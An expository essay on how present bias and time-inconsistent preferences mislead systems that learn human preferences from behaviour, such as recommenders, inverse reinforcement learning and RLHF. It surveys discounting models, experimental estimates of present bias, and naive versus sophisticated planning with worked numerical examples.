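# Time-inconsistent preferences and present bias as a problem for systems that learn preferences

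## What present bias is and why it misleads a system that learns from behavior

Present bias is the extra weight people give to immediate pleasures and discomforts, beyond any general preference for having good things sooner. Because of it, someone can sincerely plan to cook on Thursday and then order a pizza when Thursday comes. Economists and psychologists have studied the pattern for decades, mostly for its effects on saving, diet and work. It also matters in computer science, because much software infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behavior and then acts on the inference. Such a system is a preference learner, and present bias can lead it to the wrong conclusion about what someone wants.

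*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. This mostly works well, since the milk never runs out and the owner sometimes likes a sample of something new. But the owner will finish any bag of Doritos within reach, and before the pantry arrived, they limited this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects the empty bags and orders larger ones, then more of the larger ones, until the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

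The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat the large bags, but it wrongly infers that the owner wants them. Greed doesn't explain the mistake, since in the story the manufacturer does well only if owners end up liking their pantries. The owner's old shopping habits were behavior too, and they suggested the opposite preference. In the shop, the Doritos were still some hours off, and the owner could think about them coolly. When the pantry took over the shopping, it removed the one choice that showed this cooler judgment. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a survey of the economic research, describes the same split with ice cream: a person eats it whenever it is at hand but leaves it out of the cart at the supermarket.

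### The basic terms

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, with higher numbers for outcomes they like better. A reward function is the machine-learning counterpart, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The pantry's owner has a policy of eating Doritos whenever there are any, and the pantry in effect guesses a reward function from that policy.

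Discounting means giving utility less weight the later it arrives. In the standard economic model, exponential discounting, each extra week of delay reduces that weight by the same proportion. Anyone who discounts this way and prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 (Crawford, 2012, *Behavioural Economics*, lecture slides). Present bias can make these two choices differ because it further reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, the same person takes the $100.

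A person's preferences are time-inconsistent if they rank the same dated options differently as time passes, without any new information. An observer can record this as a preference reversal, a switch from the later, larger reward to the sooner, smaller one. Ericson and Laibson treat a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen as the canonical case. Participants chose a snack to be delivered in a week, and a week later got an unannounced chance to choose again. Among those who made both choices just after lunch, 26% chose something unhealthy in advance and 70% did so on the day.

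A person with present bias can conveniently be described as two selves. The acting self is the person at the moment of choice, with the preferences they hold then. The long-run self is the same person without the present bias, roughly as they are when planning well ahead. Present bias depends on when pleasure or pain arrives, so it doesn't only lead to overeating. Ericson and Laibson mention the researcher who agrees to review a paper while the deadline is far away and then keeps putting it off. They also point out that someone who loves the physical sensation of exercise would, by the same logic, exercise too much.

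### Reading wants off choices

Economists call the pantry's inference revealed preference. The idea is that people choose whatever gives them the most utility, so their choices show what they prefer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) dates it to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that its appeal is the prospect of measuring how much someone prefers one thing to another without having to ask. In 1967 Afriat gave the theory a test by working out exactly which finite records of purchases and prices some utility function could account for. But a person with a steady weakness can easily pass this test. An owner who finishes the bag every night is consistent, and the utility function that fits the record will rate Doritos highly.

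Recommender systems, the software that selects posts, videos or products to show, rely on revealed preference most directly. They predict what a person will click on or watch and put that first, presuming that the most engaging item is also the most rewarding. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. A refill of salad would have been welcome, but an empty bowl looks much the same in either case.

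Inverse reinforcement learning takes a series of observed actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Since nobody acts perfectly, researchers usually allow for error by assuming Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(αU(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility. When α is zero the choice is random, and as α grows the person comes closer to always choosing an option with the highest expected utility.

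The third case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Developers show people two answers and ask which is better, fit a reward model that predicts the verdicts, and then tune the chatbot to score well on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the fitting step as a binary logit, a textbook econometric model of choice between two options. This is the same Boltzmann rule, in which the chance that a rater picks answer A depends on how much higher A's score is than B's. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the method's use of preferences as a stand-in for values to revealed preference theory. A person who rates an answer on the spot reports their immediate reaction, which may differ from what they would think of the answer a week later, even if rating it involves none of the temptation of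 a bag of chips.

### Why more data does not help

All three methods can handle mistakes if the mistakes are random. In an invented example, a bag of Doritos gives its owner 6 units of pleasure this evening and causes 10 units of discomfort and regret later. The bag's net value is −4, so the owner's long-run self would rather not eat it. If the owner has no present bias but chooses erratically, following the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, they eat the bag on about 2% of evenings. A much more erratic owner would eat it more often, but still on fewer than half of evenings, because this kind of noise moves the probability of eating toward 50% and never past it. The owner still makes the preferred choice more often, so a learner that observes enough evenings and has the right value of α can recover the −4.

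Now suppose the owner gives later consequences only half weight. At the moment of choice the bag is worth 6 − 5 = +1, and with the same amount of noise the owner eats it on 73% of evenings. A learner that assumes unbiased choice plus noise will fit this record well with a utility of +1, which has the wrong sign. The standard error of its estimate is about 0.23 after 100 evenings and about 0.02 after 10,000 evenings from many similar owners, so the additional data makes the estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

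More data therefore won't correct the error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes RLHF as assuming that the statistical fit converges to the true ordering of the answers. In the Doritos case, the fit converges to the acting self's ordering instead. The usual check, testing the model's predictions on new data, won't catch this either. Evans and colleagues consider someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the person values. A learner that acts on its estimate may also generate more of the same evidence. The pantry buys larger bags, the owner eats more, and the record looks like stronger evidence that the owner loves Doritos.

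There is some evidence that human ratings contain systematic errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the raters who answered most inconsistently from two datasets. If inconsistency were only random error, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. Instead, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The flips alone are weak evidence, since close votes flip easily, but a 13-point shift is hard to attribute to chance. The shift could still reflect real differences of opinion between the raters who were kept and those who were removed. The inconsistency also may not be present bias, since the explanations the paper discusses are mostly about people who have no settled opinion or who form one on the spot.

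A learner can correct for systematic errors if someone knows their form. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare the task to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return gives a distance only once the speed of sound in water is known. Their example of a success is web search, where people click on the top results partly because they are at the top. Researchers measured this tendency with eye-tracking studies and corrected ranking algorithms for it. To do the same for present bias, a learner first has to distinguish it from several things that resemble it.

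### What present bias is not

Plain impatience is the easiest to separate from present bias. The person in Crawford's example who takes 10 units now over 15 next week, and would also take 10 in week 25 over 15 in week 26, cares little about the future but is consistent about it. An encyclopedia entry by Cheung (2024) contrasts two exponential discounters, one who always takes the smaller, sooner reward and a more patient one who always waits, with a present-biased person, whose choice depends on how far off both rewards are. The consistently impatient person's preferences don't conflict over time, so a pantry that followed their choices would be serving the only set of preferences they have.

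People also drop plans because their tastes have changed. If a new parent stops going out on Fridays, it would be odd for a calendar app to keep booking tables based on what they wanted before the child. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, takes the view most people would, that the new utility function seems the right one to judge by after illness or parenthood, but the old one does after a lapse into temptation. Asking again in advance can often distinguish the two cases. On Monday the parent still expects to stay home on Friday, while the Doritos eater wants small bags again. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) also separate preferences that change over a life from those that reverse merely because time passes, and complain that much AI research implicitly assumes preferences do neither.

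New information is harder to rule out. Someone who skips the gym after twisting an ankle has not been inconsistent under Ericson and Laibson's definition, which compares preferences for the same circumstances. But an observer may not know about the ankle. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, reconstruct the snack experiment without any present bias. Averaged over all its conditions, about half the participants chose a healthy snack in advance and a fifth did so on the day. Imagine that on the day four people in five find the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit, while one in five feels gorged and finds the healthy one better by 5. Anyone who does not yet know which group they will be in should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one's average advantage is negative (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). If 38% are in this position and the rest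 already know, half the participants order the healthy snack and only a fifth still want it a week later. Everyone who switches moves from healthy to unhealthy, even though all the participants are time consistent. (Strack and Taubinsky put the switchers at 38% of the participants. It should be about 30%, since a fifth of the undecided turn out to be gorged and stick with their order.) The example is contrived, but it shows that a one-way reversal does not by itself prove present bias.

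Habit can also lead people to act against their preferences, even when there is no immediate reward. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues report an audit of Facebook, whose Feed ranked posts by friends from another ethnic or religious group systematically lower. In surveys, the same users valued those posts about as much as posts by friends from their own group. The tool that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the pattern. The likely cause is that the ranking algorithm had learned from quick, automatic clicks. Letting these users choose a week in advance might help, but only because it would make them stop and think.

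A learner meant to correct for present bias needs a model of the conflict between the acting self and the long-run self. Economists have several that produce the same reversals, but the models differ on whether preferences really change with time. The learner also has to find out how much the available data can reveal about that conflict, since the same lapse might reflect a bias, a taste or new information. Finally, it has to determine which self's preferences to follow. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan count the long-run self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, while Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" already implies a mistake. Behavior alone can't show which preferences should count. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, cites Hume's point against revealed preference, that what a person does is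 a fact and no "ought" follows from it.

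## Discount functions and the measured size of present bias

A discount function D(t) is the weight a person gives now to utility that will arrive after a delay t. It equals 1 for immediate utility and normally falls as the delay grows. Whether someone will still prefer their original plan later depends on how D(t) falls, which researchers mostly describe with one of three formulas.

Paul Samuelson introduced exponential discounting, D(t) = δ^t, in 1937. Each additional day of delay multiplies the weight D(t) by the same number δ, usually a little below 1.

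Hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), comes from psychology. George Ainslie argued in 1975 that rewards lose value along a curve of this general shape, and in 1987 James Mazur fitted the formula to the choices of pigeons that could have a little food soon or more food later. The constant k measures impatience. With k = 0.2 per day, the first day of delay takes away 17% of a reward's value, but the thirty-first takes away less than 3% of what is left. (Uncertainty about whether a reward will ever arrive can produce the same curve.)

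Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the exponential formula and adds a single drop right after the present. The present has weight 1 and every later period has weight βδ^t, so a person values a series of outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on at

U = u(x₀) + β[δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …].

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation saves for the next, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in 1997. When β = 1, it is ordinary exponential discounting. A person is present-biased if β is below 1 and future-biased if it is above 1. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes Laibson's version as an approximation to the hyperbola that is easier to analyze, which is much of its appeal to economists.

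### One choice under all three

Suppose a person chooses between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and also between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. For simplicity, each dollar counts as one unit of utility, enjoyed on the day it arrives. The table gives the value of each payment at the moment of choice.

| Discount function | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
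| Exponential, δ = 0.999 | 100 | 109.9 | 97.0 | 106.6 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 100 | 99.0 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100 | 91.7 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.999 | 100 | 87.9 | 77.6 | 85.3 |

An exponential discounter answers both questions the same way, and takes the $100 now only if their δ is below 0.909. At δ = 0.9, they would value $100 a month from now at about $4. Hardly anyone is that impatient, so ordinary impatience is a poor explanation for taking the $100 now.

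The other two people both take the $100 today and plan to wait for the $110 next month, but they change their minds at different times. The hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when the $100 is 10 − 1/k days away, which is five days for k = 0.2, and prefers the $100 from then on. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches only when the $100 is available immediately. A calendar app that asked for plans three days ahead would therefore record the hyperbolic discounter's impulse to take the $100 and the quasi-hyperbolic discounter's plan to wait for the $110.

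### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Only exponential discounting rules out these switches. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call a discount function temporally consistent if a person who prefers one series of rewards to another still prefers it after both shift by the same number of periods. They cite Strotz (1955) and Lattimore and Hutter (2014) for the proof that only exponential functions meet this definition.

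If D(t) = δ^t, delaying two series by n days multiplies both totals by δ^n. Because δ^n is positive, this doesn't change which total is larger, so exponential discounting is time-consistent.

Let D be any consistent discount function with D(0) = 1, and let δ = D(1) be the weight it puts on tomorrow. A person with this function prefers x units today to 1 unit tomorrow if x > δ, and prefers the 1 unit tomorrow if x < δ. Both preferences must still hold when both dates move n days later, so D(n+1) is less than xD(n) for every x > δ and greater than xD(n) for every x < δ. Therefore D(n+1) = δD(n), which gives the exponential formula, with D(2) = δ², D(3) = δ³ and so on.

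The result depends on measuring delay from the moment of choice. Someone who always counted Saturdays double would weight days unevenly, but they would give this Saturday the same weight relative to this Sunday whether they chose on Monday or on Friday, so they would have no reason to change their plans.

Time inconsistency can leave people worse off. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise one step later for a reward of −16, and get benefits worth 30 a step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. They end up with an unused membership, which they would have ranked below both exercising and never joining at the start.

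### Measuring present bias with money

For a long time, researchers mostly measured present bias with questions about money. They found the sum X today that a participant liked as much as $50 in a month, and the sum Y in a month that the participant liked as much as $50 in two months. If utility is proportional to money, the ratio X/Y equals β. Preference reversals are easy to find with such questions. In a 1995 experiment by Keren and Roelofsma with hypothetical payments, which Reddinger (2025) describes in *Temptation*, 82% of participants preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30 weeks.

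But people seldom consume money as soon as they receive it. Someone who wants a pizza tonight can pay for it from savings or by credit card, whatever day the experimenter pays. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, point out that a participant who can borrow and save elsewhere should compare the experimenter's interest rate with the rates available outside. Their choices would then reflect those rates rather than their patience. But participants don't seem to reason this way. The money choices in the same paper implied discount rates of between about 40% and 140% a year, so it isn't clear what such choices measure.

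Distrust can also look like present bias. A participant who suspects that any later payment has a 5% chance of falling through will multiply all later payments by 0.95 but take today's cash at full value, which looks exactly like β = 0.95. People may also value certainty for its own sake. When Keren and Roelofsma gave every payment only a 50% chance of arriving, 39% chose the earlier $50 in the near pair and 33% in the distant one, so the reversal nearly vanished.

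Curved utility can also distort the estimate, because an extra dollar usually adds less utility the more dollars a person already has. If utility grows with the square root of a payment, $110 is only 4.9% better than $100, and someone who won't wait for it is less impatient than they seem. A researcher who wrongly assumed that utility was proportional to the payment would also estimate a true β of 0.95 as 0.90. Andreoni and Sprenger, in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, developed a method that estimates both curvature and β. Participants divide a budget between two dates at several interest rates. Curvature is estimated from how strongly they respond to the interest rate, and β from the difference between choices that involve today and choices that don't. To help participants trust that the later payment would arrive, Andreoni and Sprenger also gave them a researcher's business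 card. They paid part of the participation fee on each date, so that taking the later payment would be about as much trouble as taking the earlier one.

With these precautions, present bias over money mostly disappears. However, experimenters often delayed the "immediate" payment slightly so that both payments would be equally troublesome to collect. *How Soon is Now?*, a paper on an experiment in Kenya, raises the possibility that this delay hides present bias. Augenblick and colleagues paid cash on the spot and still found little present bias, with a β of 0.97 to 0.99.

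### Measuring it with work

Tedious work is a better test than money because people can't put it in a bank. Augenblick and colleagues recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of transcribing blurry Greek letters and playing partial games of Tetris. In week 1, participants divided the work between weeks 2 and 3 at five different exchange rates. In week 2, when the first share was due, they divided the work again without seeing their earlier answers. The computer then picked one of these decisions at random, and they had to carry it out. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so their choices affected when they worked but not when they got paid.

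The 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they planned ahead and 24.1 when the day came. Turning that 9% drop into a β requires an assumption about how quickly the work becomes tiresome. The researchers took the cost of e tasks, on top of ten compulsory ones, to be (e + 10)^γ, with γ above 1. A person who minimizes total discounted cost then chooses e₁ tasks today and e₂ a week later so that

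((e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10))^(γ−1) = pβδ⁷,

where p is the number of later tasks that replace one task today. When the person chooses a week ahead, both dates are in the future and β drops out of the equation. Changes in p therefore show γ, and the difference between the two sets of choices shows β. The estimates were γ = 1.59 and β = 0.89, with a standard error of 0.03 for β. At a one-for-one exchange rate and with δ = 1, someone with these values would plan 25 tasks for each week and then want to do only 21 or 22 on the day.

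In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose how much to work at various wages, now and on several later dates. The participants wanted 10–12% fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, which gave a β of 0.83, and they mostly failed to foresee this. The single drop in the quasi-hyperbolic formula would produce such a gap between the present and every later date.

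*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger bias in a more recent experiment. The researchers ran three days of online transcription and paid everyone on the third day. Payment was in the future for choices on the first two days and effectively immediate on the last, which let them estimate β separately for work and money. The estimates were 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.95 to 1.09 for money. They are imprecise because the analysis included only 80 participants, and the 95% interval around the 0.70 runs from 0.51 to 0.90.

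Present bias may not explain all of the drop in planned work. Someone who turns out to be busier than expected will also cut back on the day, and if most people overestimate their free time, such surprises won't average out. *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, by Breig, Gibson and Shrader, reports another effort experiment, which separated present bias from this optimism by looking at how participants responded to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause of the reversals and were consistent with optimism.

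The usual experiments may also understate the bias. They carry out one decision picked at random, so a participant who puts off work knows that the choice will probably not count. Reddinger asked people to divide 360 counting tasks between two Wednesdays, first on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. When each decision had a 10% chance of counting, the estimate of β was 0.895. When the Wednesday decision was certain to count, it was 0.281, as if next week's tedium were little more than a quarter as bad as today's. This is a single result, far from other estimates, and the Monday decision in this version still had only a 50% chance of counting, so the comparison mixes the effects of certainty and immediacy. But opening a bag of Doritos is both immediate and certain, so if the result holds up, the usual laboratory estimates will be a poor guide to such behavior.

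### What the estimates add up to

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used Andreoni and Sprenger's method. The average β was 0.98 to 0.99 for money and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort, depending on the statistical model. Money studies that paid the "immediate" reward by the end of the session found more present bias than those that promised it within the day, which gives some support to the objection in *How Soon is Now?*

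These averages could be too low if researchers or journals favor results that show present bias. One way to check is to compare precise studies with imprecise ones. Without any selection, the imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the same average. If the ones near or above 1 tend to stay in a drawer, the rest will lean low. Imai and colleagues fitted a line,

estimated β = a + b × standard error,

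in which a is the expected result of a perfectly precise study. For effort, b was about −2.06, so a study with a standard error of 0.05 would report a β about 0.10 too low, and a was 0.993, or practically no present bias. Two other corrections gave 0.90 and 0.93, and the paper's own summary uses only those. With 24 effort estimates from nine studies, the data can't really settle which correction is right.

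Later meta-analyses are broader but still disagree. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, included 86 studies, whatever their method of measurement. After correction, they estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for everything else (95% interval 0.64 to 0.86), and they found no evidence of selective reporting in the non-monetary estimates. Present bias was weaker for effort than for rewards such as real consumption. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, gathered 1,050 estimates from 130 studies. The estimates averaged 0.92 before correction and between 0.95 and 0.99 after it, and the signs of selective reporting were concentrated in field and effort studies.

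Present bias over money is therefore small, probably too small to explain the $100 example. With δ close to 1, a person would take the $100 only if their β were below about 0.91, so someone with the β of 0.94 that Cheung and colleagues report would wait for the $110. Present bias over effort is likely real, but its size is uncertain. The bias over food and other consumption, which matters most for the smart pantry, looks larger, but there is less evidence for it.

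Even a β of 0.75 would have milder effects than the half weight in the earlier Doritos calculation. A bag that gives 6 units of pleasure now and 10 units of regret later would be worth 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 at the moment of choice, so its owner would usually leave it alone. A learner that ignored present bias would also value the bag at −1.5, which is higher than its value of −4 to the long-run self but has the right sign. The learner would get the sign wrong only for people with a β below 0.6.

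### Differences between people

Some people probably have a β below 0.6. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β for each participant's work choices and found an average of 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.20. They classed 56% of participants as present-biased and 29% as future-biased. Some of this spread must be measurement error, because each estimate is based on only 20 decisions. Cerrone and colleagues found a similar division, with 47 of 80 participants leaning toward present bias in choices about work. In choices about money, 41 leaned toward present bias and 39 toward future bias, so the average can be near 1 even when individuals are biased in both directions.

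The participants may also be unrepresentative. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, an earlier version of their meta-analysis, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) found stronger present bias among adults in general than among university students. Augenblick and colleagues suspect that their volunteers were relatively patient, since they had agreed to work for seven weeks before receiving the $100.

It is also unclear whether a person has a single β. In the Berkeley experiment, participants' βs for work and for money had a correlation of −0.05. Cerrone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75, but both of their measures use the same choices about immediate work on the first two days, so an odd answer there shifts both measures in the same direction. In an experiment with 697 Chinese high school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found a moderate correlation between present bias for money and for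 food. A learner that measured someone's β from their spending could only roughly predict how they deal with snacks or deadlines.

A learner that used the average β of 0.91 for everyone would misjudge people whose β is well below or above it. Suppose the learner is told that the Doritos give 6 units of pleasure now and has to infer the later cost, which is really 10. An owner with a β of 0.5 acts as if the bag were worth +1, so the learner infers a cost of 5/0.91, or about 5.5, and concludes that the owner is better off eating it. An owner with a β of 1.1 acts as if the bag were worth −5, so the learner infers a cost of about 12 and would protect this owner from a temptation they don't have.

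## How present-biased people plan, and models with more than one self

A learner that knows a present-biased person's utilities and discount function exactly may still be unable to predict what they will do, because their choice today depends on what they expect to do later. Most plans take several steps, and the first is often worth taking only if the later ones follow. A model of the person's behavior therefore has to include their expectations about their own future choices.

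### Four ways to plan

In the gym example from Skalse and Abate, joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and a benefit of 30 comes one step after exercising. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the whole plan is worth +1 at the start, but exercising is worth −1 once they have joined. Going home is worth 0 at either point, so what they do depends on how they plan.

A naive person expects their later selves to follow the present plan. They buy the membership expecting to exercise, but then don't. A sophisticated person correctly predicts what their later selves will choose. They know they wouldn't exercise, so they don't join. A resolute person picks the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it whatever they would prefer later, so they buy the membership and exercise. Valued from the start, the outcome is +1 for the resolute person, 0 for the sophisticated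 person and −1 for the naive person. Skalse and Abate prove that all three would behave alike if they discounted exponentially, because the plan that looked best at the start would still look best later.

A learner that gets the type of planning wrong will also get the utilities wrong. Suppose it knows every number in the example except the benefit of exercise, and sees the sophisticated person stay home. A naive person would join for any benefit above 27, so if the learner assumes naivete, it will conclude that the benefit is at most 27, when it is 30.

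Robert Strotz (1956) and Robert Pollak (1968) described naive and sophisticated planning. Many people are probably somewhere in between. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) call someone partially naive if they know they will be present-biased later but underestimate how much. The value such a person believes their β will have, written β̂, lies between their true β and 1. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, and a fully naive person has β̂ = 1.

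A small error in this belief can be as bad as a large one. Suppose the gym-goer is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Once they have joined, exercising is again worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1. Before joining, they expect to exercise if −16 + 30β̂ is positive, that is, if β̂ is above 0.533. With a β̂ of 0.52 they don't join, but with a β̂ of 0.55 they buy a membership they won't use, just like someone who expects no present bias at all.

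There is evidence that people foresee their present bias in some cases but not in others. Some join savings clubs that lock up their money until Christmas, which would be pointless if they trusted their later selves not to spend it. People also repeatedly say they will quit smoking tomorrow, then don't. In the effort experiment by Augenblick and Rabin described earlier, participants mostly failed to foresee their own present bias, which suggests that naivete is common, at least for unfamiliar work.

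### When foresight helps and when it hurts

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) shows that foreseeing their own present bias helps people with a one-off unpleasant task, but can make things worse when they are tempted by a pleasure.

In their example, a cinema shows a mediocre movie, a good one, a great one and a Johnny Depp movie on four consecutive Saturdays, starting this Saturday. The movies are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. In one version, a person has to write a report on one of these Saturdays and miss that week's movie. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it. In the other version, the person has a coupon for one movie and can't afford to pay for another. The naive and sophisticated people both have β = 0.5, and δ is 1 for everyone.

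| Type of person | Writes the report in | Uses the coupon in |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent (β = 1) | Week 1, missing the mediocre movie | Week 4, for the Johnny Depp movie |
| Naive | Week 4, missing the Johnny Depp movie | Week 3, for the great movie |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, missing the good movie | Week 1, for the mediocre movie |

On the first Saturday, the naive person compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and decides to write the report next week. A week later they compare 5 with half of 8, and the week after that 8 with half of 13, and they put it off both times. Each time they sincerely plan to write it the following week, but they end up missing the movie they most wanted to see.

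The sophisticated person works backward from the deadline. They know that in week 3 they would put the report off, since 8 is more than 6.5. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean missing the Johnny Depp movie, which feels like a loss of 6.5, so they will give up the good movie and write the report then. Knowing this, they can safely go to the movies in week 1.

The same reasoning backfires with the coupon. In week 3 the person would use it for the great movie, because 8 now beats half of 13. So in week 2 the choice is between 5 now and half of 8, and they would use it for the good movie. That makes the choice in week 1 between 3 now and half of 5, so they go to the mediocre one. The naive person does better because they mistakenly believe they will hold out for the Johnny Depp movie, and so they keep the coupon for the first two weeks.

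For any one-off activity like these, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive person with the same preferences. This helps when the danger is delay but often hurts when the danger is acting too soon, although even then it can save someone from a bigger temptation later.

Even a slight bias can do a lot of harm if its effects build up. Suppose β = 0.9 and a chore becomes 10% more unpleasant every week until a deadline in week 21. Doing it next week always looks slightly better than doing it now, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. A naive person therefore waits until the deadline, when the chore is 6.7 times as unpleasant as in week 1, while a sophisticated person does it in week 1. Now suppose the person has a bottle of wine that gets 10% better every week until week 21. A naive person opens it in week 20, and a sophisticated person opens it in week 1. O'Donoghue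 and Rabin prove that, in general, the possible harm shrinks to nothing as β approaches 1 for sophisticated people with unpleasant tasks and for naive people with pleasures. It can remain large for naive people with unpleasant tasks and for sophisticated people with pleasures.

O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking these extreme cases too literally. Someone unsure of their own β might hold on to the wine for a while, and a naive person might eventually learn from experience. But O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people would learn quickly, since someone can know that their projects usually run late and still be too optimistic about the current one.

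Sophistication can also make a present-biased person look unusually disciplined. In another of their examples, a student can write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and misses a sports broadcast worth 3, 8 or 13, respectively. The paper will be worth 12 if written on Friday night and 18 if written on either full day, so Saturday is best in the long run. But a sophisticated student with β = 0.5 knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday. Similarly, someone who would enjoy an occasional drink but expects to lose control may never drink at all. A learner could easily conclude that the student loves working and that the non-drinker dislikes alcohol.

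Some choices do reveal the inconsistency. Suppose a person must do something once, on one of three days. On day 1 it brings no pleasure and has a later cost of 1. On day 2 it brings 5 units of pleasure at once and has a later cost of 8. On day 3 it brings 1 unit of pleasure and has no cost. A sophisticated person with β = 0.5 chooses day 1, although day 3 is better in every respect, because they know that if they waited, they would do it on day 2. No time-consistent person would choose day 1, so an observer who knew the payoffs could detect the present bias from this choice alone.

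*Choice and Procrastination* adds that a naive person can be worse off with more options. Suppose signing up for a simple pension plan takes 5 units of effort and then brings 6 units of benefit a month for decades. With β = 0.5, waiting a month would make the effort feel 2.5 units smaller but lose benefits that feel like 3 units, so the person signs up now. If they can also choose a better plan that takes 20 units of effort and brings 10 units a month, they will prefer that one. But waiting a month now makes the effort feel 10 units smaller and loses benefits that feel like only 5, so each month they plan to sign up the next month, and they spend most of their career without a plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any amount of naivete can cause severe procrastination in some situation, although each situation requires a certain minimum.

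### A game between selves

Economists model sophisticated planning as a game in which the players are the same person at different times. Each self controls only its own present action, judges the results by its own preferences and anticipates how later selves will respond. A solution specifies a choice for every situation that could arise, such that no self could do better by changing only its own choice. If there is a last period, working backward from it gives the solution, as in the movie examples.

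There may be more than one solution, as Skalse and Abate prove for hyperbolic discounting. A small change to the gym example shows how this can happen. If the benefit of exercise is 32 instead of 30, exercising is worth exactly 0 to someone who already has the membership, so they are indifferent between exercising and going home. At the start, however, joining and then exercising is worth 1.67, while joining and then going home is worth −1. Joining and exercising is therefore a solution, but so is staying home without joining because one would not exercise. An exponential discounter doesn't have this problem, because whenever a later self is indifferent between two options, the earlier selves are too.

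Assuming a 50% chance that the person exercises after joining doesn't work either, because joining would then be worth 0.33 and they should join for certain. Sophisticated people therefore don't maximize any single score for each action, although standard learning algorithms assume they do. Skalse and Abate get around this by stipulating that an indifferent person picks at random.

Exact ties are rare, but if there is no last period, there can be several solutions even without ties. Suppose the chore that gets 10% worse every week has no deadline, and a sophisticated person with β = 0.9 expects to do it only in an odd-numbered week. In an even week, waiting one more week looks slightly better than doing it now. In an odd week, waiting would mean a delay of two weeks, which looks worse (0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09), so they do the chore. Their expectation was correct, but expecting to do it only in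 an even week would have been just as correct. A learner could have the right values for this person's utilities and β, and correctly classify them as sophisticated, but still be unable to predict whether they will do the chore this week.

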